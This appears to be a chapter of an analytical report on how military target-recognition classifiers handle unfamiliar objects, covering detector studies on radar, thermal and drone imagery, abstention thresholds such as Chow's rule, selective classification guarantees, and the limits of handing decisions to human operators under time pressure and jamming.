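A military developer may have only a few labelled images of an enemy vehicle. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, studied this situation at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of which showed ships and none of which showed MSTAR vehicles. The network learned to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. He then trained a small classifier on those features, using 1 to 25 labelled images of each vehicle type.

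With 25 images per type, the classifier told five vehicle types apart with 94.0% accuracy at 15 degrees. At 30 degrees its accuracy fell to 82.0%, even though it had only four types to choose from, which should be easier. A network trained only on the labelled images scored 88.5% and 76.3% in the same two tests.

Inkawhich also tested whether the classifier's confidence could reveal unfamiliar inputs. He trained it on seven of the ten MSTAR types and held back the other three as unknown vehicles. For comparison, he used data less like the training images, such as simulated vehicles, handwritten digits and random noise. He trained one version of the classifier normally and the other with outlier exposure, using the 100,000 unlabelled images as the sample outliers. The table gives the AUROC with 25 labelled images per type.

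| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

After ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about noise and digits than about real vehicles of the types it knew. Outlier exposure corrected this almost completely, but it hardly improved detection of the held-back vehicles, which matter most in weapon use. Training with fewer labelled images made those vehicles much harder to detect as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 67.2% with five images per type and 56.0% with one, which is only slightly better than guessing.

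The change of angle caused a second problem, because familiar vehicles seen at 30 degrees scored about as low as unknown vehicles seen at 15 degrees. A threshold strict enough to catch most unknown vehicles would also flag most familiar ones at the steeper angle, and a looser threshold would let many unknown vehicles through. Inkawhich concludes that a developer using this design cannot have both high accuracy at the two angles and reliable detection of unknown vehicles.

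### When a flag says little about errors

Flagging every image taken at the new angle is useful if the classifier has stopped working there, but a mistake if it still works. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study by US Navy and Air Force researchers and a contractor, tested whether a detector's flags can distinguish these two situations.

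Researchers trained 50 copies of a small network on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, with heavy noise added, and examined four in detail. The simulated radar pointed down at an angle of no more than 16.5 degrees. They used a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. It correctly flagged every image of household objects and every image of random noise.

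The table gives the results for 114 real MSTAR images taken at about 30 degrees. The images cover two of the ten vehicle types used in training, so the correct label was always one of the options.

| Network | Right on all images | Images flagged | Right when flagged | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.3% | 100 | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| B | 67.5% | 101 | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| C | 44.7% | 93 | 38.7% | 71.4% |
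| D | 80.7% | 109 | 79.8% | 100.0% |

The detector flagged more than 80% of the images for every network, although network A got about three quarters of them wrong and network D got about a fifth wrong. A weapon that used network D and held fire at every flag would lose 87 correct answers to avoid 22 wrong ones. Holding fire would be sensible with network A, but that network was also wrong about nine of the 14 unflagged images.

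Flags were more informative on 1,345 real images taken at lower angles, close to those in the training data. Network A was wrong on 48% of the flagged images and 24% of the others. But the detector left most images unflagged, and it missed between 44% and 77% of the errors, depending on the network. On simulated images without the added noise, it flagged 66% for network A, although the network classified 98% of those flagged images correctly.

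Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot replace a measure of the classifier's performance. The evidence comes from one detector, one network design and a small sample of 114 images, though the researchers mention similar results with another method. One would expect this result if unfamiliarity and misclassification are separate problems, as with the tank in snow.

### It depends which vehicles are missing

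Lee and Kim, at Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, varied which MSTAR vehicles they left out of the classifier's training set. They retrained the network for each combination, using a quarter of the available training images. They set the detector's thresholds in advance, at the most extreme scores among the training images, because a developer would have no unknown vehicles to tune them on. The table gives their results for the Mahalanobis detector.

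| Vehicles missing from the training data | AUROC | Unknown vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer, T-62, T-72, truck, anti-aircraft gun | 91.0% | 79.6% |
| Howitzer, BMP-2, scout car, two personnel carriers | 44.9% | 8.9% |
| BMP-2, one personnel carrier, bulldozer, truck, anti-aircraft gun | 71.6% | 39.7% |
| Howitzer, BMP-2, one personnel carrier | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| All except howitzer, BMP-2 and scout car | 91.8% | 21.6% |

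The first two rows use the same ten vehicles with the known and unknown halves swapped. That change alone took the detector's result from good to worse than guessing. The first and last rows have almost the same AUROC, but the preset thresholds caught about 80% of the unknown vehicles in one case and 22% in the other. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks images, but a weapon's threshold has to be set correctly before the weapon encounters the unknown vehicles.

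In their introduction, Lee and Kim make the stronger claim that a preset threshold becomes less accurate as a detector meets more new unknown targets, until it no longer filters them out. They cite earlier research to support this. Their own tests change the known vehicles along with the unknown ones, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of adding new targets one after another.

The claim could be true simply because the mix of unfamiliar vehicles changes. A threshold that misses 10% of tractors and 90% of tracked harvesters will look excellent if the developers test it only on tractors. Once half of the unfamiliar vehicles are harvesters and half are tractors, the same threshold and network will miss 50% overall. The miss rate would fall if the new vehicles were easy to detect, so a decline in performance is likely but not inevitable.

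Their remedy is to subtract the features of training images from those of the new image and examine how spread out the differences are. In the hardest case, with the known and unknown halves swapped, this raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 44.9% to 63.1% and the share of unknown vehicles it detected from 8.9% to 35.3%. The method helped some other detectors less and made some results worse. Scarce training data also made detection worse. When Lee and Kim cut the training set from 1,784 images to 90, the AUROC of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector fell from 94.6% to 59.6%.

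Newer networks trained on large collections of satellite and radar images have not removed this dependence. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on civilian ships. It used two radar datasets, with resolutions of about 1.5 metres and about 20 metres, and left out cargo ships, tankers or fishing vessels in turn.

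When tankers were left out of training, distance to the nearest class average gave an AUROC of 87.9% on the sharper images and 48.0% on the coarser ones. Each figure is the best result among six networks, and a developer without examples of the missing ship could not have known which network would do best. Monte Carlo dropout stayed between 49% and 52% in every case. Awais and colleagues expected this because they applied dropout only to the small classifier at the end of each network.

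They also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other, with every ship type included. One classifier reached 64.5% accuracy on the sharper images by labelling nearly everything a cargo ship. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels.

### Thermal cameras and drone footage

Recent tests with other sensors show similar drops in accuracy, which indicate how badly a warning may be needed. The tests did not include unfamiliarity detectors, so they do not show whether a detector would give that warning.

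In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find and identify vehicles in a US Army collection of thermal videos. The vehicles were a tank, an armoured vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV, filmed by day and night at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Mean average precision, which combines how many targets a system finds with how many of its detections are right, was 99.6% at the training distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres.

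The first figure overstates the system's performance. The collection has one video per vehicle for each distance and time of day, so the training and test frames came from the same one-minute recordings. At 3 kilometres, the score was 62.2% for the tank but 16.3% for the pickup, and barely a quarter of the objects the system labelled as pickups were pickups.

For drones, the most useful new evidence comes from *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), in which European defence companies and research institutes tested eight families of ready-made object-detection models. They used 3,316 frames of people and vehicles filmed at a French military site and at a testing facility near Kongsberg in Norway. Only the project's partners hold this footage, so none of the models can have trained on it.

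The task was easier than target recognition because the researchers merged tanks, military trucks, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle". Even so, the best model's average precision only approached 30%. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results on the aerial footage and worsened them on the ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from snowy Norway, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data.

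### The Air Force test and the 2020 demonstration

The best-known example of an overconfident military classifier was reported in the 2021 Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time, and he blamed the training data.

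If 90% was the program's average confidence, its calibration error was at least 65 percentage points, about twice that of a single CIFAR-10 network on the most heavily damaged photographs. But the 90% could instead be the share of cases in which the program gave a high-confidence answer. Defense One does not give the number of images, the type of sensor or network, how the testers measured confidence, or what counted as a right answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the project can tell which change caused the failure. The report does not mention an out-of-distribution detector, so the test is evidence of overconfidence and not of a failed warning system.

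Later accounts have made the test sound more realistic than the original Defense One report did, which described only an experimental program and a change of sensor data. In 2026, for example, Katie Livingstone wrote in Air Force Times that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

*Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article in Popular Science, describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article does not name the company or report the algorithm's confidence. One video cannot show how often such errors happen, but here the algorithm confused two things that look nothing alike to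 a person, in material the company had chosen to present.

### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

In all these tests, the researchers or chance decided which unfamiliar objects the detector would encounter. In war, the enemy also influences what the detector encounters. A decoy tank is designed to look like a real one, so its builders are trying to produce the feature collapse that made the harvester undetectable. Camouflage instead makes a real tank look like something else or go unnoticed.

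Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the share of objects of type *i* that a detector misses, and *q<sub>i</sub>* that type's share of all unfamiliar objects. A test reports the average, but an enemy who knows which type gets through can use only that one:

$$\text{average miss rate} = \sum_i q_i\, m_i, \qquad \text{miss rate against an informed enemy} = \max_i m_i$$

For example, a test might include 900 tractors, 90 buses and 10 tracked harvesters, and the detector might miss 5% of the tractors, 10% of the buses and 80% of the harvesters. Overall, it would miss 62 of the 1,000 objects, or 6.2%. If an enemy used only decoys that resemble tanks as closely as the harvesters do, it would miss 80%. The enemy may be able to find such a decoy without understanding the network, by watching which decoys draw fire.

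The worst results in the radar studies are therefore a better guide than the averages to how much protection a detector would offer in wartime. In several of them, the detector performed close to chance, even though nobody had chosen the vehicles or ships to deceive it.

A stricter threshold reduces the danger from decoys but makes camouflage more effective. If a net makes a tank look unfamiliar, a weapon that holds fire on unfamiliar objects will not fire on it. Camouflage may also stop the system from detecting the tank at all, leaving it no object to score. In a Military Times report carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not supported by a published test, but he has little reason to understate his product's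 abilities.

Published measurements of deliberate manipulation mostly come from outside the military. For example, Hein and colleagues altered noise to raise a network's confidence, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network never detected it. Physical objects can also mislead a system. Popular Science describes how researchers slightly altered a speed limit sign and caused a Tesla to accelerate to 85 miles per hour, and how a paper label made an image classifier mistake an apple for an iPod.

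Radar operators also face jamming, in which an enemy transmits signals to hide or imitate a target. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tests a network under several kinds of jamming at once. The network recognises targets from range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance. It accepted 99.75% of known targets, and its AUROC for unknown ones was 90.5%. These results are strong, but the network had learned its features under the same jamming conditions, and an enemy would prefer a kind of jamming that the developers had not included.

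Training against manipulation has the same weakness. With Hein and colleagues' ACET method, the network caught nearly all of the altered noise, but this shows only that their own search for harmful changes no longer succeeded, and a better search might. Certified detection is meant to replace such tests with a proof. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed a method in 2020. For a given unfamiliar image, it calculates a ceiling on the classifier's confidence that holds for every version of the image in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Training on sample outliers then lowers these ceilings. If the ceiling for a tractor photograph is 40% and the weapon holds fire below 90%, no change within the limit can make the weapon accept that photograph.

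The proof covers small changes to the pixels of one image, but a net, a coat of paint or an inflatable copy of a tank changes the picture far more. Certification also cannot help with the harvester, because the network is already 99.9% confident on the unaltered image, so any valid ceiling on its confidence must be at least that high.

### What remains secret

Armed forces rarely publish tests of the systems they use. Safdar and colleagues attribute the shortage of large thermal datasets to confidentiality. Officials approved the studies by Inkawhich and by Rainey and colleagues for public release, and less flattering or more revealing results may never have been released.

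Public figures for systems in service are second-hand. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 on Maven, a US system that helps analysts find targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures do not show whether Maven's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

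The open literature therefore does not show whether any fielded weapon has a detector for unfamiliar objects, what threshold it uses, or how often it misses them. A military developer may have far more images than MSTAR contains and may combine radar with other sensors, which could produce much better results than those published. But it may have tested only against vehicles and decoys it already knew about.

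## Deciding when to abstain and what it costs

A detector score or confidence figure affects a weapon's behaviour only after someone has chosen the threshold at which the weapon holds fire. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the weapon encounters objects it was not trained on.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that engaging the wrong object costs 100 units of harm, holding fire costs 1, and engaging the right object costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the classifier's answer is right, engaging has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*). Engaging is therefore the cheaper choice only if

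$$100\,(1-p) < 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > 0.99$$

More generally, let *c* be the loss from holding fire divided by the loss from a wrong engagement. The weapon should engage only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. This is Chow's rule, which Chao K. Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the probabilities are correct, no other rule produces fewer errors at the same rate of abstention.

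The rule can fail when the classifier's confidence is unfounded, as with the second tractor photograph, which it labels a tank with 97.6% confidence. At that confidence, the formula gives an expected cost of 2.4 for engaging, so the weapon holds fire. Doubling the pixel values raises the confidence to 99.96% and lowers the expected cost to 0.04, so the weapon engages. The real cost of engaging is 100 in both cases, because the object is a tractor. The weapon held fire in the first case only because the network's unfounded confidence happened to be below 99%.

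*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probabilities Chow's rule needs are especially hard to estimate with deep networks. The rule can tolerate some error in them, since it depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But a threshold of 99% is hard to check, because a developer needs 299 answers without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a group of answers has an error rate below 1%.

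*Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A developer who knows that the classifier is overconfident about trucks could require 99.9% confidence for trucks and 99% for tanks. This would not help with a tractor that the classifier labels a tank.

The penalty for holding fire also varies. For a ship with a missile approaching, it might be 50 instead of 1, which lowers the confidence threshold to 50%. At a penalty of 67, the threshold drops to 33%, and a three-class classifier would never hold fire, because its confidence in its top class is always at least a third.

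### Accuracy and coverage

People may not agree on such costs, or be willing to state them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to fix the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it. Researchers call a system that answers some cases and abstains on others a selective classifier. It combines a classifier *f* with a selection function *g*, which equals 1 if the system accepts the classifier's answer and 0 if it abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among them:

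$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\,g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Suppose the classifier labels ten vehicles, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. The fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. If the weapon accepts only the top three, its coverage is 30% and its risk is zero. With the top five, the risk is 20%, and with all ten it is 30%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

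A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between real systems and this ideal to ambiguous inputs, models too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as changed conditions. Temperature scaling can make confidence figures more suitable for Chow's rule, but it does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the answers.

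A developer can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting abstentions when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process them. If a weapon detects 1,000 objects an hour and its operator can check 20, it can refer only 2% of them. The threshold then depends on how many objects the operator can check, even if far more than 2% are unfamiliar.

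### A guarantee for accepted answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds a threshold with a guaranteed maximum error rate. The developer chooses that rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The method ranks a set of labelled images by confidence and tries a threshold. If the threshold accepts *n* images and *k* of those answers are wrong, the method calculates the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

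$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

If *b* is below the chosen maximum, the method tries a looser threshold. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each threshold it tries gets an equal share δ′ of the permitted failure probability.

The table gives the share of test images that Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifiers accepted, with δ set at 0.1%.

| Guaranteed maximum error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
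|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

Without abstention, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Rejecting about a fifth of the images guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% on the rest. On the harder datasets, guaranteeing at most 2% meant rejecting roughly three quarters of the images.

A strict guarantee also requires many labelled images. Even if the method tried only one threshold, a 1% limit with δ at 0.1% would require 688 accepted answers without an error. A developer with 25 spare images each of tanks, trucks and launchers could not show an error rate below 3.9%, even at the weaker 95% level and with every answer correct. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared several scores on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, a score based on the entropy of the probabilities accepted 84.8% of test images. With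 250 calibration images, a score based on feature distance could not meet the limit at any threshold. The study was small and tested only one network on undamaged images.

Like the conformal guarantees, Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the later ones are independent samples from the same distribution. Suppose the threshold accepts the classifier's answers for 780 of 1,000 familiar vehicles, and about 8 of those answers are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the weapon also meets 100 unfamiliar tractors and the threshold accepts its answers for half of them, all 50 of those answers are wrong, which brings the total to 58 wrong out of 830. The error rate rises to 7% even though the guarantee was calculated correctly, because the tractors don't come from the calibration distribution.

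### Whether dedicated detectors beat plain confidence

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the classifier's own confidence to decide which answers to accept. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with other methods from the literature, including detectors built for unfamiliar inputs, and none of them beat it across the full range of tests. The tests used photographs, wildlife-camera images and medical slides, and included damaged images, new classes, and new subtypes of known classes. A new subtype is comparable to an unfamiliar model of tank.

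Jaeger and colleagues scored each method by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error on new subtypes was 7.0% with plain confidence and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis detector. On new classes from CIFAR-10, the detector was slightly better, at 21.9% against 23.8%. They conclude that dedicated detectors help only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when new objects look very different from the training data. They also argue that the field tests these detectors on the wrong task, because it measures how well they recognise outliers rather than how well they catch the classifier's errors.

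They also found a practical fault in plain confidence. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round very high probabilities to exactly 1 and can no longer rank them. For a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic, 85.9% in the usual 32-bit, and 69.3% in 16-bit. This matters for a small munition, whose processor may use low precision to save time and power. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax step reduces the rounding.

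Newer test results are mostly similar. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 19 existing scores on ImageNet networks under changed conditions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 80.7% on one network and 42.3%, worse than guessing, on another. Plain confidence scored about 85% on both.

Shin and Kim's method combines confidence with a measure of how typical the image's features are of the predicted class. It equalled or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. On three of the networks, average AUROC rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The method would miss the combine harvester on tracks because, as Shin and Kim acknowledge, it cannot catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

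Shin and Kim tested only errors on classes the networks knew, so their results are little evidence of how networks handle unfamiliar objects such as tractors. A weapon has to deal with both known and unfamiliar objects, and may need two tests. Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, suggests setting separate thresholds for how anomalous an input is and for the calibrated confidence, and having the system answer only if the input passes both. The extra test adds false alarms. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of familiar vehicles, independently of the other, together they reject 9.75%.

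### When unfamiliar objects are rare

Suppose a weapon detects 10,000 objects, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its out-of-distribution detector wrongly flags 5% of the familiar objects and misses 40% of the unfamiliar ones. It therefore flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar objects and 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Only about one in nine of the 555 flags is correct, and 40 unfamiliar objects go unflagged.

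If π is the share of unfamiliar objects, *d* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.11$$

The detector is 12 times as likely to flag an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, but there are 99 times as many familiar ones, so it raises about eight false alarms for every genuine one. An operator who sees that many false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously.

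The table shows how the threshold affects both kinds of error for the same 10,000 objects, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width. This detector would have an AUROC of about 91%, similar to good results on public benchmarks. The last column counts 1 for each familiar object on which the weapon holds fire and 100 for each unfamiliar object that it mistakes for a familiar one and engages.

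| False alarm rate | False alarms | Unfamiliar objects caught | Unfamiliar objects missed | Genuine share of flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 67 | 25% | 6,799 |
| 5% | 495 | 60 | 40 | 11% | 4,495 |
| 10% | 990 | 73 | 27 | 7% | 3,690 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 85 | 15 | 4% | 3,480 |
| 40% | 3,960 | 95 | 5 | 2% | 4,460 |

If errors are weighted this way, the setting with the lowest penalty in the table makes the weapon hold fire on a fifth of all genuine targets. A commander might well reject that setting, which would mean they do not consider a wrong engagement 100 times worse than a lost opportunity.

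### Setting the threshold in advance

The threshold with the lowest total penalty depends on the share of unfamiliar objects. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were unfamiliar, a 1% false alarm rate would give a penalty of about 770 and a 20% rate about 2,100. If 1,000 were unfamiliar, the 40% rate would have the lowest penalty in the table. Developers cannot know this share beforehand, because it depends on whether the weapon flies over farmland at harvest time and how many decoys the enemy puts out.

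They also cannot estimate how many unfamiliar objects a given threshold will miss, because they have no representative sample of those objects. In Lee and Kim's radar tests, preset thresholds caught very different shares of the unknown vehicles, depending on which vehicles were missing from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues note that researchers often ignore the choice of threshold.

The crew could not reliably correct the threshold after deployment from the number of flags alone. In the example, the detector raised 555 flags, while 10,000 familiar objects would produce about 500. The extra flags could come from unfamiliar objects or from a false alarm rate of about 5.5% instead of 5%, which a change in the weather could easily cause. To find out which, someone has to examine a sample of the objects, including unflagged ones, because the flagged ones don't show what the detector misses.

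### Many frames of one object

A camera may record 30 images of a tractor in a second. If the detector had an independent 40% chance of missing the tractor in each image, it would miss it in five consecutive images only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01).

Frames of the same object are not independent, however. If the network mistakes the tractor for a tank because of its outline, it will probably do so in the next frame as well. In the extreme case, the detector misses 40% of tractors in every frame and catches the rest in every frame, so five frames are no better than one. For averages, statisticians express this as an effective number of observations, where *n* is the number of frames and ρ the correlation between their scores:

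$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty frames with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent frames. Frames from a different angle or sensor would be less correlated and therefore more useful.

The same dependence undermines error guarantees. If a guarantee requires 688 independent images, a developer cannot meet that requirement with 688 video frames of one tank, even if the system answers correctly on all of them. The developer also learns little about other tanks from those frames.

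### Learning when a human does better

All these rules test whether the machine is sure enough, but not whether whoever takes over would do better. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time on poor photographs, and an operator who sees only the same photographs is right 70% of the time. Chow's rule with a 99% threshold would refer these photographs to the operator, who is more likely to be wrong.

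In learning to defer, the system also learns from the human's record. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to pass a case on. Each training example contains an image *x*, its correct label *y* and the expert's answer *m*. The network gets one extra output for deferral, ⊥, next to its ordinary classes, and the training penalty is

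$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log q_\perp(x)$$

where *q* is the softmax probability over all the outputs, including deferral. The first term is the ordinary training penalty. The second applies only when the expert was right, and it pushes the network towards deferring on similar images.

The blurred vehicle is equally likely to be a truck or a launcher, and suppose the operator is right 85% of the time because a heat sensor shows where the engine is. The penalty is lowest when the outputs for truck, launcher and deferral are in the ratio 50:50:85. Softmax makes the outputs add up to one, so they are about 27%, 27% and 46%, and the system defers. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it will defer whenever the operator is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer.

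A system can learn when to defer to an operator only for the kinds of cases in its training data. To learn that operators are better at recognising tractors, it needs images of tractors, each with an operator's answer and a label that is treated as correct, such as "not a target". The operators should also give their answers under realistic conditions. An operator who had a minute per image in an exercise may do much worse with three seconds and a failing radio link, and the system would then defer too often.

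If the training data contain no tractors, the network isn't trained to defer when given an image of one. Deferral is another output with its own logit, and the tank logit may be higher. Adding images of other vehicles to the training data has the same limits here as it does for a "none of the above" class.

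## Handing the decision to a human

Suppose the system flags a tractor and refers it to an operator. The operator has to look at the picture, decide what it shows and send back an answer before the weapon must act. The weapon therefore has to raise its flag at some minimum distance from the object:

$$d_{\min} = v\,(t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{turn}})$$

Here *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other, *t*<sub>link</sub> is the round-trip radio delay, *t*<sub>look</sub> is the time the operator needs, and *t*<sub>turn</sub> is the time the weapon needs to carry out the answer. If these times are one, seven and two seconds, the handover takes ten seconds. The table applies this to three kinds of weapon, with invented speeds.

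| Weapon | Closing speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | What it can do meanwhile | Price of not firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | 28 m/s | 280 m | Circle and look again | The target may escape |
| Missile in its final approach | 600 m/s | 6 km | Keep flying | The missile is wasted and comes down somewhere |
| Air-defence battery facing an incoming missile | 600 m/s | 6 km | Track the object | The people it protects may die |

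An object twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, so the classifier and the operator both have a poorer image while the object is still far enough away to leave time for a decision. If the system flags the object only once the image is sharp, it may be too late for the operator to respond.

The loitering munition is best able to wait for a human decision, because it can circle while the operator thinks and photograph the object from another side. If its battery runs low before the operator answers, it needs a rule for what to do. A missile two kilometres from its target arrives in just over three seconds, so a person has to make the judgement earlier. Its designers can let it explode early, or steer towards a spot that someone chose before launch if that spot is still empty. For the air-defence crew, every second of waiting makes the object harder to intercept if it is a missile,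 but firing kills the pilot if it is a friendly aircraft.

### One operator and many flags

These figures assume that the operator is free to look. Suppose instead that one operator oversees 100 loitering munitions, and each refers an object every 20 minutes on average. That makes five pictures a minute. At ten seconds per picture, the operator is busy for 50 seconds of every minute, which sounds just about manageable. But the pictures arrive at irregular intervals and sometimes bunch together. With *s* for the time per picture and ρ for the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait before the operator even starts on a picture is

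$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{0.83 \times 10}{2 \times 0.17} \approx 25 \text{ seconds}$$

if the pictures arrive at random. With 120 munitions, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would grow without limit.

Most of the pictures will also show ordinary vehicles, because unfamiliar objects are rare. When only one flagged object in nine is really unfamiliar, an operator who approves them all without looking will usually be right and will have little reason to start looking. This alarm fatigue is worst with a detector that rarely finds an unfamiliar object.

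Many alarms at once can also hide the cause of a problem. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag covered one indicator light and another had failed. Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous system depends on how much damage it can do before a person corrects it, including the damage it does while the person works out what has gone wrong.

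### When jamming removes the operator

An operator can help only if there is a link to the weapon, and armies often want autonomy because the enemy jams that link. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes onboard systems that can find the target again and continue their programmed task after jamming cuts off the operator. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Jamming therefore removes the operator who could check a doubtful target, such as a tractor, just when the drone begins to depend on its own classifier.

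With many drones in Ukraine, the person decides before the link fails, which reduces this problem. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot flew it with a control stick, chose a target on a video monitor and saw a red flash, which meant the drone had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road.

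A reporter watched the test, but the drone carried no explosive, the car was part of the demonstration, and NPR mentions no jamming or decoys. The manufacturer, The Fourth Law, says that such drones are hard to jam and that safeguards keep them from going rogue. Its head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, also says that AI can make a defender "10,000 times more effective", a sales claim unsupported by any measurement.

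In this design, a person identifies the target and the network mainly has to keep following it, which is easier than finding a tank among tractors. The red flash confirms the lock, but it isn't evidence that the object is a legitimate target. According to the company, the drone's computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At 28 metres per second, this takes about 18 seconds, long enough for villagers to climb onto a truck or for the drone to switch to a similar vehicle at a junction. If jamming has cut the link by then, nobody can intervene.

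Other drones search for the target themselves. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) reports that Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet munitions towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets there. He said developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. An outside analyst's description is better than a maker's, but this one doesn't include an error rate.

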